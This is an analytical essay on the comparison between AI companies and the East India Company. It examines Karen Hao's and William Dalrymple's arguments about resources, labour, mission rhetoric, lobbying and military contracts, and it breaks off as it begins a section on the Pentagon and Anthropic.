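# The comparison of AI companies to the East India Company

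## What the East India Company was, and how technology firms came to be compared to it

The East India Company was an English, later British, trading corporation that ruled large parts of India from the middle of the eighteenth century until 1858. Critics of the artificial intelligence industry now often compare the Company to AI companies, meaning the firms that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The journalist Karen Hao made the comparison while promoting the 2025 book *Empire of AI*, and the historian William Dalrymple, who has written about the Company for years, made it at length in The New York Times in August 2026. The comparison covers several different claims. Some concern companies that take resources and cheap labour while professing a noble mission. Others concern companies that acquire the powers of a state, and what a government can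 do about them. All of them rely on the Company's 274-year history and on a few figures that people tend to repeat without saying what they measure.

### The Company from 1600 to 1874

On 31 December 1600 Elizabeth I granted a charter to a group of 218 merchants and investors, most of them Londoners. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, it gave them exclusive rights over English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope for fifteen years. This made the East India Company a chartered company, a business that a monarch or state creates by formal grant and gives special rights, usually a monopoly of some trade. It was also a joint-stock company, which could sell tradeable shares to any number of investors at a time when most businesses were family partnerships. The charter did not mention holding territory overseas, but as Dalrymple points out in *The First Predator*, a 2015 essay in Open, it did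 allow the Company "to wage war".

The merchants used that permission on their first voyage. In 1602 James Lancaster's ships captured a 1,200-ton Portuguese vessel in the Malacca Straits, and the booty helped pay for a trading post at Bantam, on Java. Around 1670 Charles II widened the grant to let the Company acquire territory, mint money, command fortresses and troops, make war and peace, and try civil and criminal cases.

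For a century and a half, though, the Company was a small presence in Asia. In 1614 it had a permanent staff of six and worked out of its governor's house, while the Mughal emperor Jahangir ruled roughly 100 million people. It went to war with the Mughals in 1686 and lost. Its envoys had to prostrate themselves before the emperor Aurangzeb and pay an indemnity.

The Company's chance came when Mughal power broke up in the eighteenth century. At Plassey in 1757, about 3,000 men under Robert Clive, a Company officer, defeated the Nawab of Bengal, who governed the richest province of the old empire. The nawab's commander had conspired with the Company beforehand, and this plot mattered more to the outcome than the fighting did. Clive then transferred at least £2.5 million from the defeated rulers to the Company's treasury, according to Open, and went home with a personal fortune of £234,000.

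In 1765, after Company troops had beaten him, the emperor Shah Alam granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. European traders had long had to ship silver to India to pay for cloth, because Indians wanted few European goods. The Company could now buy Bengali cloth with the taxes it collected from Bengalis. Famine struck Bengal in 1769–70 and killed millions, land revenue fell short, and by 1772 the Company needed a government rescue. In return, it had to accept closer supervision by Parliament.

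The Company continued its conquests regardless, and took Delhi in 1803. As its territory grew, its commercial role shrank. Parliament opened the India trade to other British merchants in 1813 and ended the Company's trading altogether in 1833. The Company still had shareholders, but its only business was now government. Its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the following year the Government of India Act transferred its territories and army to the Crown. The Act left the Company a powerless shell, which Parliament wound up only in 1874, though some accounts end in 1858. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2026), an essay on AI and international law, says incorrectly that the 1858 Act dissolved the Company.

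### A company that was also a state

Historians call the East India Company a company-state, meaning a chartered company that also held powers of government, such as waging war, taxing and judging. Philip Stern coined the term, and Andrew Phillips and J.C. Sharman took it up in *Outsourcing Empire*. A review of their book in the history journal Connections explains that European rulers wanted empires but found them ruinously expensive to win and police. Companies with private investors could cover the cost, and in return rulers let them exercise powers that normally belong to states. Because these companies did not depend on their home governments for money, they could also adapt to local conditions, paying tribute to strong Asian rulers and coercing weak ones.

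The best-known description of the Company dates from 1788, when Edmund Burke, the politician who led the prosecution of its former governor-general Warren Hastings, called it "a state in the disguise of a merchant". The line is often quoted with "guise" for "disguise", and *From East India Company to Big Tech*, an August 2025 cover story in the Indian magazine The Week, dates it to the late 1770s. The same article reports that a London court also treated the Company as a state. When the Nawab of Arcot, a ruler in southern India, sued the Company there in 1791 over a debt, the court refused to hear the claim because it regarded the two sides as independent sovereigns.

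Scholars disagree about when the Company changed from a merchant into a state. Dalrymple dates the change to August 1765, when the Company took control of Bengal's taxes and "ceased to be a conventional corporation". Stern argues that it was a political body from its origins. An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on corporate power, offers evidence that partly reconciles the two views. It draws on the records of all 16,740 meetings of the Company's managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. Early on, they treated their powers as lent by the Crown. After the conquest of Bengal they began to claim those powers as their own, and Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company were "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country".

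People who describe the Company as a trader that grew into a ruler suggest that any firm might do the same if it became rich enough. Stern, however, argues that the Company's charter gave it authority to govern long before it had much territory. No technology firm has ever held such a charter.

### The army and the trade figures

In 1769, Clive told Parliament that the Company had 50,000 soldiers. Three larger figures for 1803, the year the Company took Delhi, come from Dalrymple's work. The essay in Open puts the army at 260,000, twice the size of Britain's. The blurb for *The Anarchy*, Dalrymple's 2019 history of the Company, gives the same total, according to LibraryThing's *The Anarchy*. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, took a figure of nearly 200,000 by 1803 from the same book. A passage from the book quoted in the blog Isegoria's *Around 600 well-trained Company civil servants,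 guarded by 155,000 Indian sepoys* (2023) gives 155,000 sepoys, Indian soldiers with European training, after the Battle of Delhi.

The two lower numbers can both be right, since one counts sepoys and the other the whole army. The highest probably belongs to a later date. Sangam's article *'The Anarchy' by William Dalrymple* puts the army's peak at around 250,000 in the early nineteenth century, but gives no year. "Nearly 200,000 in 1803" is the safer figure, and 260,000 is better presented as a peak.

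The trade figure is much less reliable. Chesterman writes that the Company "controlled half of global trade" in the early nineteenth century. The Week puts the share at nearly half at an unspecified peak, and Sangam puts it at 50% around the time of the 1773 bailout. The claim goes back at least to 2002, when the British Library published an exhibition book by Anthony Farrington. The bookseller Awesome Books carries a description of the book in which the Company controlled "half the world's trade". AM Digital, which publishes the Company's archives online, gives nearly half on one page and "over a quarter" on another, *Selection Criteria*. None of these passages gives both a year and a method of counting.

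Dalrymple's 2015 essay made a much smaller claim, that by 1803 the Company was generating close to half of *Britain's* trade. The two claims cannot both be true, because if the Company's business had been half of Britain's trade and half of the world's, Britain's trade would have been the whole world's.

Figures for particular routes are easier to defend. ProMarket gives the English share of Asian trade as a quarter in 1650, a third in 1780 and two-thirds in 1820. That presumably means Europe's trade with Asia, since Asian merchants had a large commerce of their own, and by 1820 the English share included private British traders as well as the Company. In the essay of August 2026, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted, Dalrymple credits the Dutch East India Company with about 72% of the seaborne trade around the Cape in the 1710s, and the English side with three-quarters of the shipping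 tonnage between Europe and Asia in the 1820s. That last share was a commanding position on one very profitable route, but it doesn't measure trade within Europe, across the Atlantic or inside Asia.

### From corporations in general to Facebook

Writers first used the Company as a warning about big business in general, rather than technology firms in particular. Nick Robins, author of *The Corporation that Changed the World*, wrote in Cathay Pacific's travel magazine that its story anticipates the questions people now ask corporate giants about executives' wealth, stock market bubbles, tax schemes and the treatment of employees.

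William Dalrymple's essay, which The Guardian ran on 4 March 2015 according to the reposted copy (Dalrymple 2015, *The East India Company*), calls ExxonMobil, Walmart and Google "tame beasts" beside the East India Company, which he says has no exact modern equivalent. He points out that Walmart owns no nuclear submarines and that "neither Facebook nor Shell possesses regiments of infantry". But the essay's conclusion, in Open, is that the most powerful corporations do without armies because they can rely on governments to protect their interests and bail them out. *The Anarchy* repeated the point about armies four years later. It spends only a few pages on contemporary corporations, as the review in History News Network's *William Dalrymple’s Case Study* notes, so readers who cite it against Silicon Valley are mostly drawing their own lessons from the history.

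The earliest Indian comparison of a technology firm to the East India Company that can be dated with confidence is from February 2016, and it was about Facebook. Facebook was offering Free Basics, a service that let people visit websites it had approved without paying for data. On 8 February, India banned differential pricing for internet services, which ended the service there (Ray Chaudhury, 2016). Marc Andreessen, a Facebook director, complained on Twitter that anti-colonialism had been economically catastrophic for India, then deleted the post and apologised. *Facebook And Internet Colonialism* (Sharma, 2016) collected the replies. One user wrote that Facebook saw itself as "the new East India Company, the colonial saviours of poor brown India", and several others also mentioned the Company.

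These users objected to a foreign firm that presented a commercial scheme as a gift to the poor. Deepika Bahri, a scholar of postcolonial literature whom Sharma quotes, listed similarities with colonialism, none of which involved armies or taxes: arriving like a saviour, talking of equality and rights, masking the profit motive, working with local elites and accusing critics of ingratitude.

### Data colonialism

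Around the time of *The Anarchy*, the media and communication scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias were developing a more general theory, which they called data colonialism. They argued that companies which collect people's data for profit are continuing the colonial taking of land and resources. Couldry explained the reasoning in about 2021 for *Is big tech the new East India Company?*, an article in the trade magazine ITPro. He argued that technology firms treat the record of daily life as theirs for the taking, as colonisers treated land, and justify this by the belief that more data is always better, where colonisers relied on their own claimed superiority. Couldry expects the result to be a new social order that manages people much more closely to extract value.

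The same article describes Michael Kwet's different idea of "digital colonialism", the domination of another territory through ownership of its software, hardware, networks and intellectual property, with the United States far in the lead. Firms enter a market before local rivals can compete, as Uber did in parts of Africa, and then stop other platforms from connecting with theirs. Couldry's version can happen to anyone with a phone, wherever they live.

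Kwet's account is closer to the Company's history because it involves a foreign power and a captured market. Couldry's analogy with land has an obvious weakness. When a company copies a person's data, the person still has whatever the data described, unlike a farmer who loses a field, and the company gains from the value it creates with the copy. Couldry also says it is too early to know whether data colonialism will develop as historical colonialism did over four centuries. Both theories are about colonialism in general, and the comparison with the East India Company came from the magazine's headline.

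These comparisons caught on partly because critics of Silicon Valley changed their vocabulary. After Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance in 2013, they talked mostly of mind control and behavioural conditioning, according to *Digital Bandung* in The Ideas Letter. Later they turned to the language of empire, which directs attention to power, land and energy. Kwet's article alone has more than 1,000 academic citations, according to The Ideas Letter.

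### Amazon, and then AI

The comparison has also been applied to Amazon, which trades in goods, as the Company originally did. In September 2021, *Panchjanya*, a weekly with links to the Hindu nationalist organisation RSS, put Jeff Bezos on its cover under the title "East India Company 2.0". The Week (2021) reported the magazine's charges that Amazon wanted a monopoly of the Indian market, had paid large bribes for favourable policies, and was trying to seize Indians' economic, political and personal freedom. Scroll.in's *RSS-linked magazine targets Amazon, calls it ‘East India Company 2.0’* covered Amazon's response that it had helped small businesses and that 300,000 new sellers had joined it during the pandemic.

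The comparison reached AI companies later, at first as an extension of the complaint about platforms. A 2025 cover story in The Week begins with Facebook, which it likens to Fort St George, the fortified post from which the Company's settlement at Madras grew. It then turns to the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate building project and World, a venture co-founded by OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, that gives people digital tokens in exchange for scans of their irises. As the article goes on, the analogy shifts to firms that serve their own state, however much they may threaten other states. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Princeton, told the magazine that technology giants are increasingly instruments of state power, as the Company was for the British Crown. The article's main example is Nvidia's agreement to hand the US government 15% of its revenue from China.

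The political scientist Allison Stanger applied the comparison directly to AI in "The AI Raj", an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. StratNews Global's *India's Second Colonization* summarizes her as arguing that the Company began as a trading venture and ended up governing much of India, and that AI giants are now moving the same way. On this account, India could lose its sovereignty from within as foreign firms came to dominate its flows of information, digital infrastructure and monetary system. Chesterman, writing in January 2026, finds that the power of today's technology giants rivals the Company's. He concedes that they may lack its economic and military weight, and bases the comparison on their cultural and political influence, which is harder to measure.

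Indian critics have continued to apply the comparison to large technology firms of all sorts. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, wrote in February 2026 that Big Tech is bigger than most sovereign nations and that "'East India Company' is the way to think about them". According to Business Today's *‘Bigger than nations’* (2026), he was responding to Google's parent Alphabet borrowing $32 billion within 24 hours, along with a 100-year Google bond. Vembu had made the comparison several times before, and he has a commercial interest in it because Zoho's office software competes with Google's and Microsoft's. In June 2026, *The new East India Company has no ships* (Siddiqi, 2026) applied the comparison to YouTube because of the profits the platform makes from Indian video creators.

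## Karen Hao's version: resources, labour and a noble mission

*Empire of AI*, published in May 2025, is a history of OpenAI whose central argument is that AI companies are empires. Hao's comparison with the East India Company is narrower, and she makes it most fully in an interview about the book. The two claims need different evidence, though people often treat them as one. A firm could take other people's resources and underpay its workers, as empires did, without following the Company's path from trade to government.

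### The book's argument

The argument grew out of "AI Colonialism", a series in MIT Technology Review. Hao has since dated the series to 2021, but it opened in April 2022 with *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order*. It covered surveillance technology in South Africa, data-labelling firms in Venezuela, ride-hailing drivers in Indonesia and a Māori couple in New Zealand taking back control of their community's data. Its introduction drew on the theory of data colonialism and conceded that AI companies do not repeat the violence of the European empires.

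In *Decolonizing the Future*, an interview for Tech Policy Press, Hao told Hendrix (2025) that she first applied the word "empire" to the industry as a whole. The book applies it to each company separately, because the old empires justified themselves by claiming to be better than their rivals. In the passage that introduces the idea, reproduced in the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao*, Hao writes that empires seized resources that were not their own, exploited the labour of subjugated people, projected ideas of their own superiority, and cited the need to compete with other empires. The passage is about European colonialism in general and does not mention the East India Company, but Hao did have the Company in mind. She reread Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* while writing, according to a Mashable interview that CCStartup reposted.

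Hao told the podcast Speaking Out of Place that she had begun to put her argument differently after finishing the book. In interviews she usually gives four parallels: AI companies lay claim to resources that are not theirs, exploit labour, monopolise the production of knowledge, and tell a story in which a good empire must defeat an evil one. The good empire's mission to civilise the world is part of that story, though in *Why AI Companies Are ‘Modern-Day Empires’* (Kuo, 2025) Hao counts it as a fifth feature.

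Hao thinks the parallel people most underestimate is control of knowledge. She said in Analyse Asia's *The AI Industry Is Building Modern Empires with Karen Hao* that most AI researchers now work for the industry or take its money, so governments struggle to find independent experts who can check companies' claims. She compares this to a world in which fossil fuel companies paid most climate scientists. That comparison describes the problem better than the imperial one because it identifies the conflict of interest. Hao does not draw on the East India Company's own dealings with scholars, which the historian Joshua Ehrlich describes in a book discussed in Ehrlich and Venkat's *CASI Deep Dive*.

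How well the word "empire" fits OpenAI depends on how strictly one defines it. The Ideas Letter gives the classic definition of an empire as a large, expanding polity that rules diverse populations through difference and hierarchy. OpenAI has users, contractors and suppliers in many countries, but it does not govern them. Hao calls the word a metaphor, and a metaphor can fit in some respects without meeting the definition. The East India Company met the definition literally, so comparing OpenAI to the Company is a stronger claim than calling OpenAI an empire.

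### The Company passage

Hao made that stronger claim in the Tech Policy Press interview, after Hendrix asked about OpenAI's deals with foreign governments. She began by saying that the United States is an empire too, a point the book leaves as an "undertone". She said Silicon Valley's corporate empires and the American state were now allied, each using the other to strengthen itself, and she cited the East India Company as a historical precedent.

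In Hao's account, the Company began with broadly mutual trade, which gave it economic leverage in India that became political leverage. Eventually it could do as it liked while other people bore the consequences, and it became an imperial power. The British Crown backed it throughout, then nationalised it, and India formally became a colony. Before that, Hao said, a company had ruled the subcontinent for "a couple hundred years".

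Hao is right that a private company conquered much of India and the state then took it over, but she overstates the length of the Company's rule by about half. The Company traded in Asia for a century and a half before it won the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765, and it governed for 93 years after that, or 101 counting from the battle of Plassey. Its early trade was also less peaceful than Hao suggests, as it captured a Portuguese ship on its first voyage and went to war with the Mughals in 1686. It also faced some consequences, since Parliament attached conditions to its rescue in 1773 and later put Warren Hastings on trial.

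The order of events is a more serious problem for the argument. In Hao's account, economic leverage produces political power. In Bengal, much of this happened in the opposite order, as the Company won military victories and then used the resulting taxes to buy cloth. If conquest came first, a firm that grows rich through trade is not necessarily on its way to political power like the Company's.

Hao said that "we're literally seeing this play out again", citing as evidence that companies and governments were investing in each other's data centres. These investments match the early part of her sequence, the building of economic ties, but the later part, in which a company comes to rule, was a prediction.

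As Hao promoted the book, the comparison became more prominent, often in other people's words. The episode notes for Novara Media's *Silicon Valley Insider Exposes Cult-Like AI Companies*, from June 2025, describe "striking similarities" between OpenAI and the Company. The notes for Keen On America say Hao argues that OpenAI is a colonial power akin to the Company, but the wording is the show's. A report from the Bangalore Literature Festival says that she compared OpenAI to a modern East India Company, then lists the four parallels, none of which is specific to the Company. In the summer of 2026 she appeared on Empire, the history podcast that Anita Anand and William Dalrymple launched. Its producer, Goalhanger, asks in the episode notes how Silicon Valley's rhetoric echoes the Company's. The passage that introduces the book's central metaphor doesn't mention the Company, although listeners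 could easily conclude that it is the book's main model.

### Annotators in Kenya and weavers in Bengal

Hao's evidence on labour comes largely from data annotation, the paid work of labelling text and images so that companies can train or filter AI systems. Before OpenAI released its models as consumer products, it wanted a filter to catch violent and sexual text. It hired Sama, an outsourcing firm, which assigned the work to people in Kenya. They read passages from the worst parts of the internet, along with others that OpenAI had prompted its own models to write. They sorted each passage by whether it was violent or sexual and, if it was sexual, whether it involved abuse and whether the abuse involved children.

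One of them, Mophat Okinyi, worked on the sexual content team. Hendrix says Okinyi's quota was 15,000 items a month, or one every 42 seconds over 22 eight-hour days. Hao says the pay was $2 an hour. She says the work broke Okinyi and others, as similar work had broken social media moderators before them, and that Okinyi's wife left him and took his stepdaughter.

In eighteenth-century Bengal, the Company's agents advanced weavers money for cloth to be delivered later. After the conquest, they could set the price themselves and stop weavers from selling to anyone else. William Bolts, a former Company employee with a grudge against it, wrote in 1772 that they enforced these terms with fines, imprisonment and flogging.

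In both cases, a rich foreign buyer worked through intermediaries, and most of the value ended up far from the people who did the work. But the Company could hold wages down because it had become the government, or close to it, and could punish weavers who sold elsewhere. Neither OpenAI nor Sama had that kind of power over Okinyi. The pressure on annotators is economic, as in Venezuela, where the 2022 series found labelling firms recruiting people made desperate by the country's collapse.

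Hao contrasts the $2 with the million-dollar pay packages of OpenAI's researchers, and says that only ideology can explain the gap. Ordinary labour markets explain a good deal of it. Few people can do frontier research and several rich companies compete for them, while many Kenyans can classify text and have few better offers. This does not excuse the conditions, because a company that knows the material is traumatic can pay higher wages and provide counselling and shorter shifts, even if the local market does not require it.

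Hao also counts automation as a form of labour exploitation. OpenAI defines its goal as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and she argues that such systems weaken workers' bargaining power even before they replace anyone. The Company offers no precedent for this, because it made its money selling the cloth of Bengal's weavers and needed them to keep weaving.

### Whether data is "taken"

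The first parallel concerns resources, both data and physical. Hao says that companies took the personal information of billions of people who never agreed to its use in AI, and treated it as theirs to use. She told the festival audience in Bangalore about artists whose work trains models without credit or payment, and parents who post pictures of their children without knowing that a model may be trained on the pictures. A 2025 article that Picciano reposted reports that Meta scraped the web with little regard for copyright and considered buying the publisher Simon & Schuster to get more data.

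A farmer in Bengal who paid the Company's taxes no longer had that money, and when the harvest failed in 1769 he could starve without it. An illustrator whose pictures go into a training set still has the pictures, so the comparison has the same weakness as Couldry's analogy with land.

The reply is that the illustrator may still lose commissions if a model trained on her pictures produces similar ones for almost nothing. She will then have helped, unpaid, to build her own competitor. She has also lost the chance to refuse. Both losses are real, but they fall on different people. Lost income matters to those who sell the kind of work that models now produce. It hardly applies to a family photograph, where the complaint is about privacy and consent. The counterargument is that people have always learned from published work without asking permission, and that competing with someone you learned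 from is not theft. How far that holds for a company that copies millions of works is a copyright question that the history of Bengal does little to settle.

Electricity and water are closer to the historical case, because whatever one user takes is unavailable to others. Hao says that when she was writing the book, OpenAI was considering supercomputers that would draw five gigawatts, close to New York City's average demand. A year later, she told Analyse Asia, Sam Altman was talking about 250 gigawatts. That was an ambition, not yet a building programme. Her most detailed example of a threat to a community's resources concerned water, and it contained a large mistake.

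### The water figure in Chile

In 2019, during a long drought in Chile, Google applied to build a data centre in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in greater Santiago. MOSACAT, a local group of water activists, read the 347-page filing and found that the site could draw 169 litres of drinking water a second. *Empire of AI* said that this was more than a thousand times what the population of Cerrillos consumed. Hao repeated the claim in the Tech Policy Press interview.

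Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, saw that the book's figure for water use in Cerrillos could not be right. It implied that each resident used about a fifth of a litre a day, when people need at least two litres just to drink (Masley, 2025, *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*). He guessed that someone had mistaken cubic metres for litres, which would make the town's consumption look a thousand times too small.

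Hao replied under Masley's post that the figure came from the local water authority, in answer to a freedom of information request, and had seemed strange to her too. Her Chilean collaborator had asked the authority about the units and heard nothing back, so they relied on local journalists and organisations who vouched for the numbers. After Masley's post the collaborator asked again, and it turned out that the official document had labelled cubic metres as litres. Hao acknowledged the mistake publicly in November 2025 and published a full correction that December (Hao, 2025). Google's maximum came to 5.33 billion litres a year and the residents' use to 5.10 billion, a ratio of 1.045, not 1,045 as in the book. The sentence now reads that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos".

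At the same time, she corrected a second passage in the book, which had said that AI could "consume" up to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The study behind that figure projected withdrawals, most of which power stations return to the source. Masley noted that the study's estimate for water lost to evaporation was about a tenth as large.

They still disagree about Cerrillos. Masley objects that 169 litres a second was the most Google could draw, and that a Google site in Oregon with a similar permit used about a fifth of its allowance. He also compares Google's use with that of the whole water system, which serves some 650,000 people and includes businesses, and so arrives at an increase of about 3%. Hao answers that it would be speculation to assume an unbuilt site will use less than its maximum, and that companies sometimes ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain.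 Measured against Masley's wider system, Google's maximum would be an increase of about 10%. That is a serious demand in a drought, but far smaller than the original claim.

Experts who spoke to WIRED (2025) took a similar view of data centres generally. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell, saw no nationwide crisis in the United States but expected big problems in places already short of water. Masley goes further, arguing in *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026) that data centres are not especially resource-intensive.

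Google never used the water. A court ordered it to reconsider the effect of climate change on the aquifer, and WIRED reports that Google halted the project in 2024. In Uruguay, another of the book's cases, a researcher sued the environment ministry to find out how much water a Google data centre would need. He won, and after protests Google switched to a design that cools without water. Hao presents the Chilean case as a hopeful one, in which unpaid activists in a poor neighbourhood changed the plans of one of the world's richest companies. But it fits the comparison poorly, because Bengal's taxpayers had no court that could make the Company reconsider.

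Masley thinks the error reflected the chapter's framing. The chapter describes torture and plunder under colonial rule, then presents data centres as a continuation. If a country is simply trading some water for taxable industry, he argues, the chapter's central narrative is false. The unit mistake came from a Chilean office and is unrelated to the empire argument, but a reader who already expects plunder is less likely to question an impossible number. The book had been out for six months before Masley questioned the figure.

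### The promise to benefit humanity

The last parallel is between OpenAI's stated purpose and the colonial powers' civilising mission, their claim that colonial rule benefited the people under it. OpenAI says it wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, to benefit all of humanity. Bellan (2025) writes in *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI, AGI evangelists* that the equivalent for Europe's empires was Christianity and saving souls.

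Hao's best evidence for this is OpenAI's reply when she reported on the Kenyan annotators for The Wall Street Journal. As she remembers it, the company told her that such work was necessary to its mission of benefiting humanity. In a passage from her book that the host of Speaking Out of Place read back to her, Hao writes that a mission of this kind attracts talent, gathers capital while clearing away regulation and dissent, and stays vague enough for leaders to reinterpret as they need. The story of a dangerous rival also helps. OpenAI's rival was first Google and later China. Hao summed up the attitude of the industry's founders as "it'll go well as long as I do it".

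The East India Company, however, is a poor example of a missionary empire. For most of its history it was openly in business to make money, and it restricted Christian missionaries, fearing they would cause unrest, until Parliament made it admit them in 1813. Talk of improving India grew as the Company's trade declined. OpenAI, by contrast, began as a nonprofit with a mission and added a profit-making arm when it needed capital. Spain's empire in the Americas, with its priests and conversions, fits Hao's language of heaven and hell much better.

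Her criticism of the mission also relies on doubts about AGI. In the Scientific American interview *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she calls AGI "unmoored" because there is no scientific consensus on what intelligence is. She told Kuo that neither the people who expect AGI to bring utopia nor those who expect catastrophe have any evidence. In Bangalore she said that most scientists did not think the field was even on the way to AGI. She told Analyse Asia that benchmark scores for closed models are "effectively useless" because outsiders cannot tell whether a model has learned a skill or memorised the answers.

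Results from 2026 have weakened some of these arguments more than others. AI systems proved famous mathematical conjectures that people had failed to settle for decades. They could not have memorised the proofs, because none existed, so there is now some evidence for the companies' expectation of very capable AI. There is still no agreed definition, although this matters less as the systems do more. It is also still uncertain whether AI that can prove theorems will lead to utopia, catastrophe or neither.

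The moral argument holds up better than the technical one. A civilising mission could be sincere, and even bring some benefits, while still serving as an excuse for what the rulers did. *Does the AI industry operate like a modern colonial empire?*, a sympathetic review in Science News, highlights the question "a better future for whom?", which Hao asks of OpenAI's promise. That question becomes more pressing if AGI turns out to be possible.

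The Center for Digital Action, in a more doubtful review, notes that Hao uses "AI empire" as a normative judgment as well as a description. It says the book does less to weigh possible futures than to list the unacceptable consequences of the present course, and it is reluctant to treat the outcome as settled. The concern about the word is fair. Most readers know how the European empires behaved and how they ended, so calling a company an empire condemns it before anyone has examined its particular contracts, data sets or water permits.

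## The claim that technology firms are acquiring the powers of a state

Hao's comparison is mostly about what AI companies take and how they justify it, whereas Dalrymple's August 2026 New York Times essay is about what technology firms can do to governments. Dalrymple argues that the East India Company bought influence in Parliament, became too important to public finance for the state to let it fail, made its own decisions about war and peace, and yielded only to legislation. He thinks technology firms are on the same path and in many ways already as powerful as the Company at its height. He concludes that the American government can still control them, but may not be able to for long.

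In *The Anarchy*, Dalrymple took comfort from the fact that modern corporations have no regiments, but he now calls this "the innocent conclusion of a more innocent age". He bases his case on comparisons between facts about the Company and facts about technology firms, and some of these comparisons are much closer than others.

### Influence in Parliament and in Congress

In 1693 a parliamentary investigation found that the Company had used its own shares to buy favours from ministers and members of Parliament. Afterwards it backed friendly candidates instead. Dalrymple says that around 40% of MPs were shareholders and that one in 20 sat on the Company's board. The second figure cannot be right, because one in 20 of the 558 MPs would be 28, and the board had only 24 directors.

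He compares this with the $36 million that the biggest technology firms spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, when they had roughly one lobbyist for every two members of Congress. Technology companies and executives also gave $35 million to President Trump's inauguration fund, and Elon Musk spent $290 million on the 2024 elections.

An MP who owned Company stock lost money if Parliament treated the Company harshly, while a lobbyist has to persuade a legislator who may have nothing at stake. A closer equivalent would be the technology shares that members of Congress own, but Dalrymple gives no figure for those. Musk is a better example, since he spent the money and then received a position in government.

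Political spending does not always work, however. *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* (Common Dreams) cites more than $180 million of spending on the 2026 midterms by political groups working for crypto, AI and pro-Israel donors, but gives no separate figure for AI. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favouring AI safety did well.

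### Market value, and the crisis of 1772

Dalrymple says Nvidia's market value, over $5 trillion, is roughly equal to Germany's gross domestic product (GDP). But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because market value is what investors will pay today for all of a company's future profits, while GDP is what a country produces in a single year.

His better measure of the Company is its yearly spending in Britain, which was about a quarter of what the British government spent. Fortune (October 2026), in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, reported capital spending plans by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that add up to about $740 billion for 2026. That is about a tenth of the roughly $7 trillion the US government spends each year. The companies' figure leaves out wages and other running costs but includes spending abroad.

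The Company's finances became a national problem in June 1772, when Alexander Fordyce, a Scottish banker who had speculated heavily in its stock, disappeared and left debts of £550,000. His bank failed, another followed within a week, and the panic spread to the rest of Europe. The Company was already short of revenue after the famine in Bengal, and by the autumn its directors were asking for a bailout. Parliament could hardly refuse, because many of its members held Company stock, public credit depended heavily on that stock, and the Company had agreed in 1767 to pay the government £400,000 a year.

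In 1773 the government lent the East India Company £1.4 million. To help the Company repay it, Parliament passed the Tea Act, which let it ship its unsold tea directly to America and undercut the merchants there. That December, protesters threw tea into Boston harbour. The Act helped bring on the war in which Britain lost 13 colonies, but Dalrymple overstates its role when he writes that it cost Britain those colonies. Colonists had been resisting British taxes since 1765, and Parliament's punishment of Massachusetts after the protest also helped cause the war. He is right, though, that a law meant to help one company sell its tea did damage far beyond that company.

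AI investment is now large enough that people worry about a similar bailout. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future spending by five firms, which includes leases of up to 30 years. Those firms have other profitable businesses to absorb losses, but a company that only makes AI models does not. Dalrymple's essay, however, describes no modern bailout. The closest things in it are tariff exemptions and an executive order against state AI regulation, neither of which rescued an insolvent firm.

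### Starlink and military contracts

Dalrymple's strongest modern evidence comes from Ukraine, where one businessman, Elon Musk, limited what a state at war could do. After Russian strikes destroyed communications networks in 2022, Ukrainian forces came to rely on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX, to control drones, correct artillery fire and talk to the front line. That year Musk declined to enable coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea because he feared escalation, which reportedly frustrated a Ukrainian naval drone operation.

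Musk could do this because Ukraine had no substitute. Dalrymple reports that SpaceX launched about three-quarters of everything put into orbit in 2025 and owns almost two-thirds of working spacecraft. Still, Musk's power was to withhold a service, whereas the Company could start a war, pay for it out of taxes and keep the territory. Governments can also build alternatives, and China plans two networks with more than 27,000 satellites in total.

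Musk's hold over Ukraine came from satellites and did not depend on an AI model. SpaceX does now have a large AI business, and *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) uses the company's Colossus 2 site as the benchmark for the world's largest AI data centre.

The evidence about AI itself consists mainly of military contracts. Palantir, a data analysis company, has a $1.3 billion contract for the Pentagon's AI targeting programme. The Pentagon also awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Musk's xAI. OpenAI dropped its ban on military work, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. These firms are becoming important to the military, but contractors also depend on their customers. More than 40% of Palantir's revenue comes from the US government, whereas the East India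 Company paid its soldiers with Indian taxes and did not depend on a customer in this way.

Dalrymple also mentions that the US Army commissioned three executives, from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, as reserve lieutenant colonels in 2025. He thinks this puts them ahead of the Company men, who had to buy seats in Parliament. However, those seats let the Company men vote on the Company's affairs, whereas lieutenant colonels have to follow orders.

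### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest confrontation so far between an AI company and the American state was over the state's attempt to remove the company's limits on violence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been supplying US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

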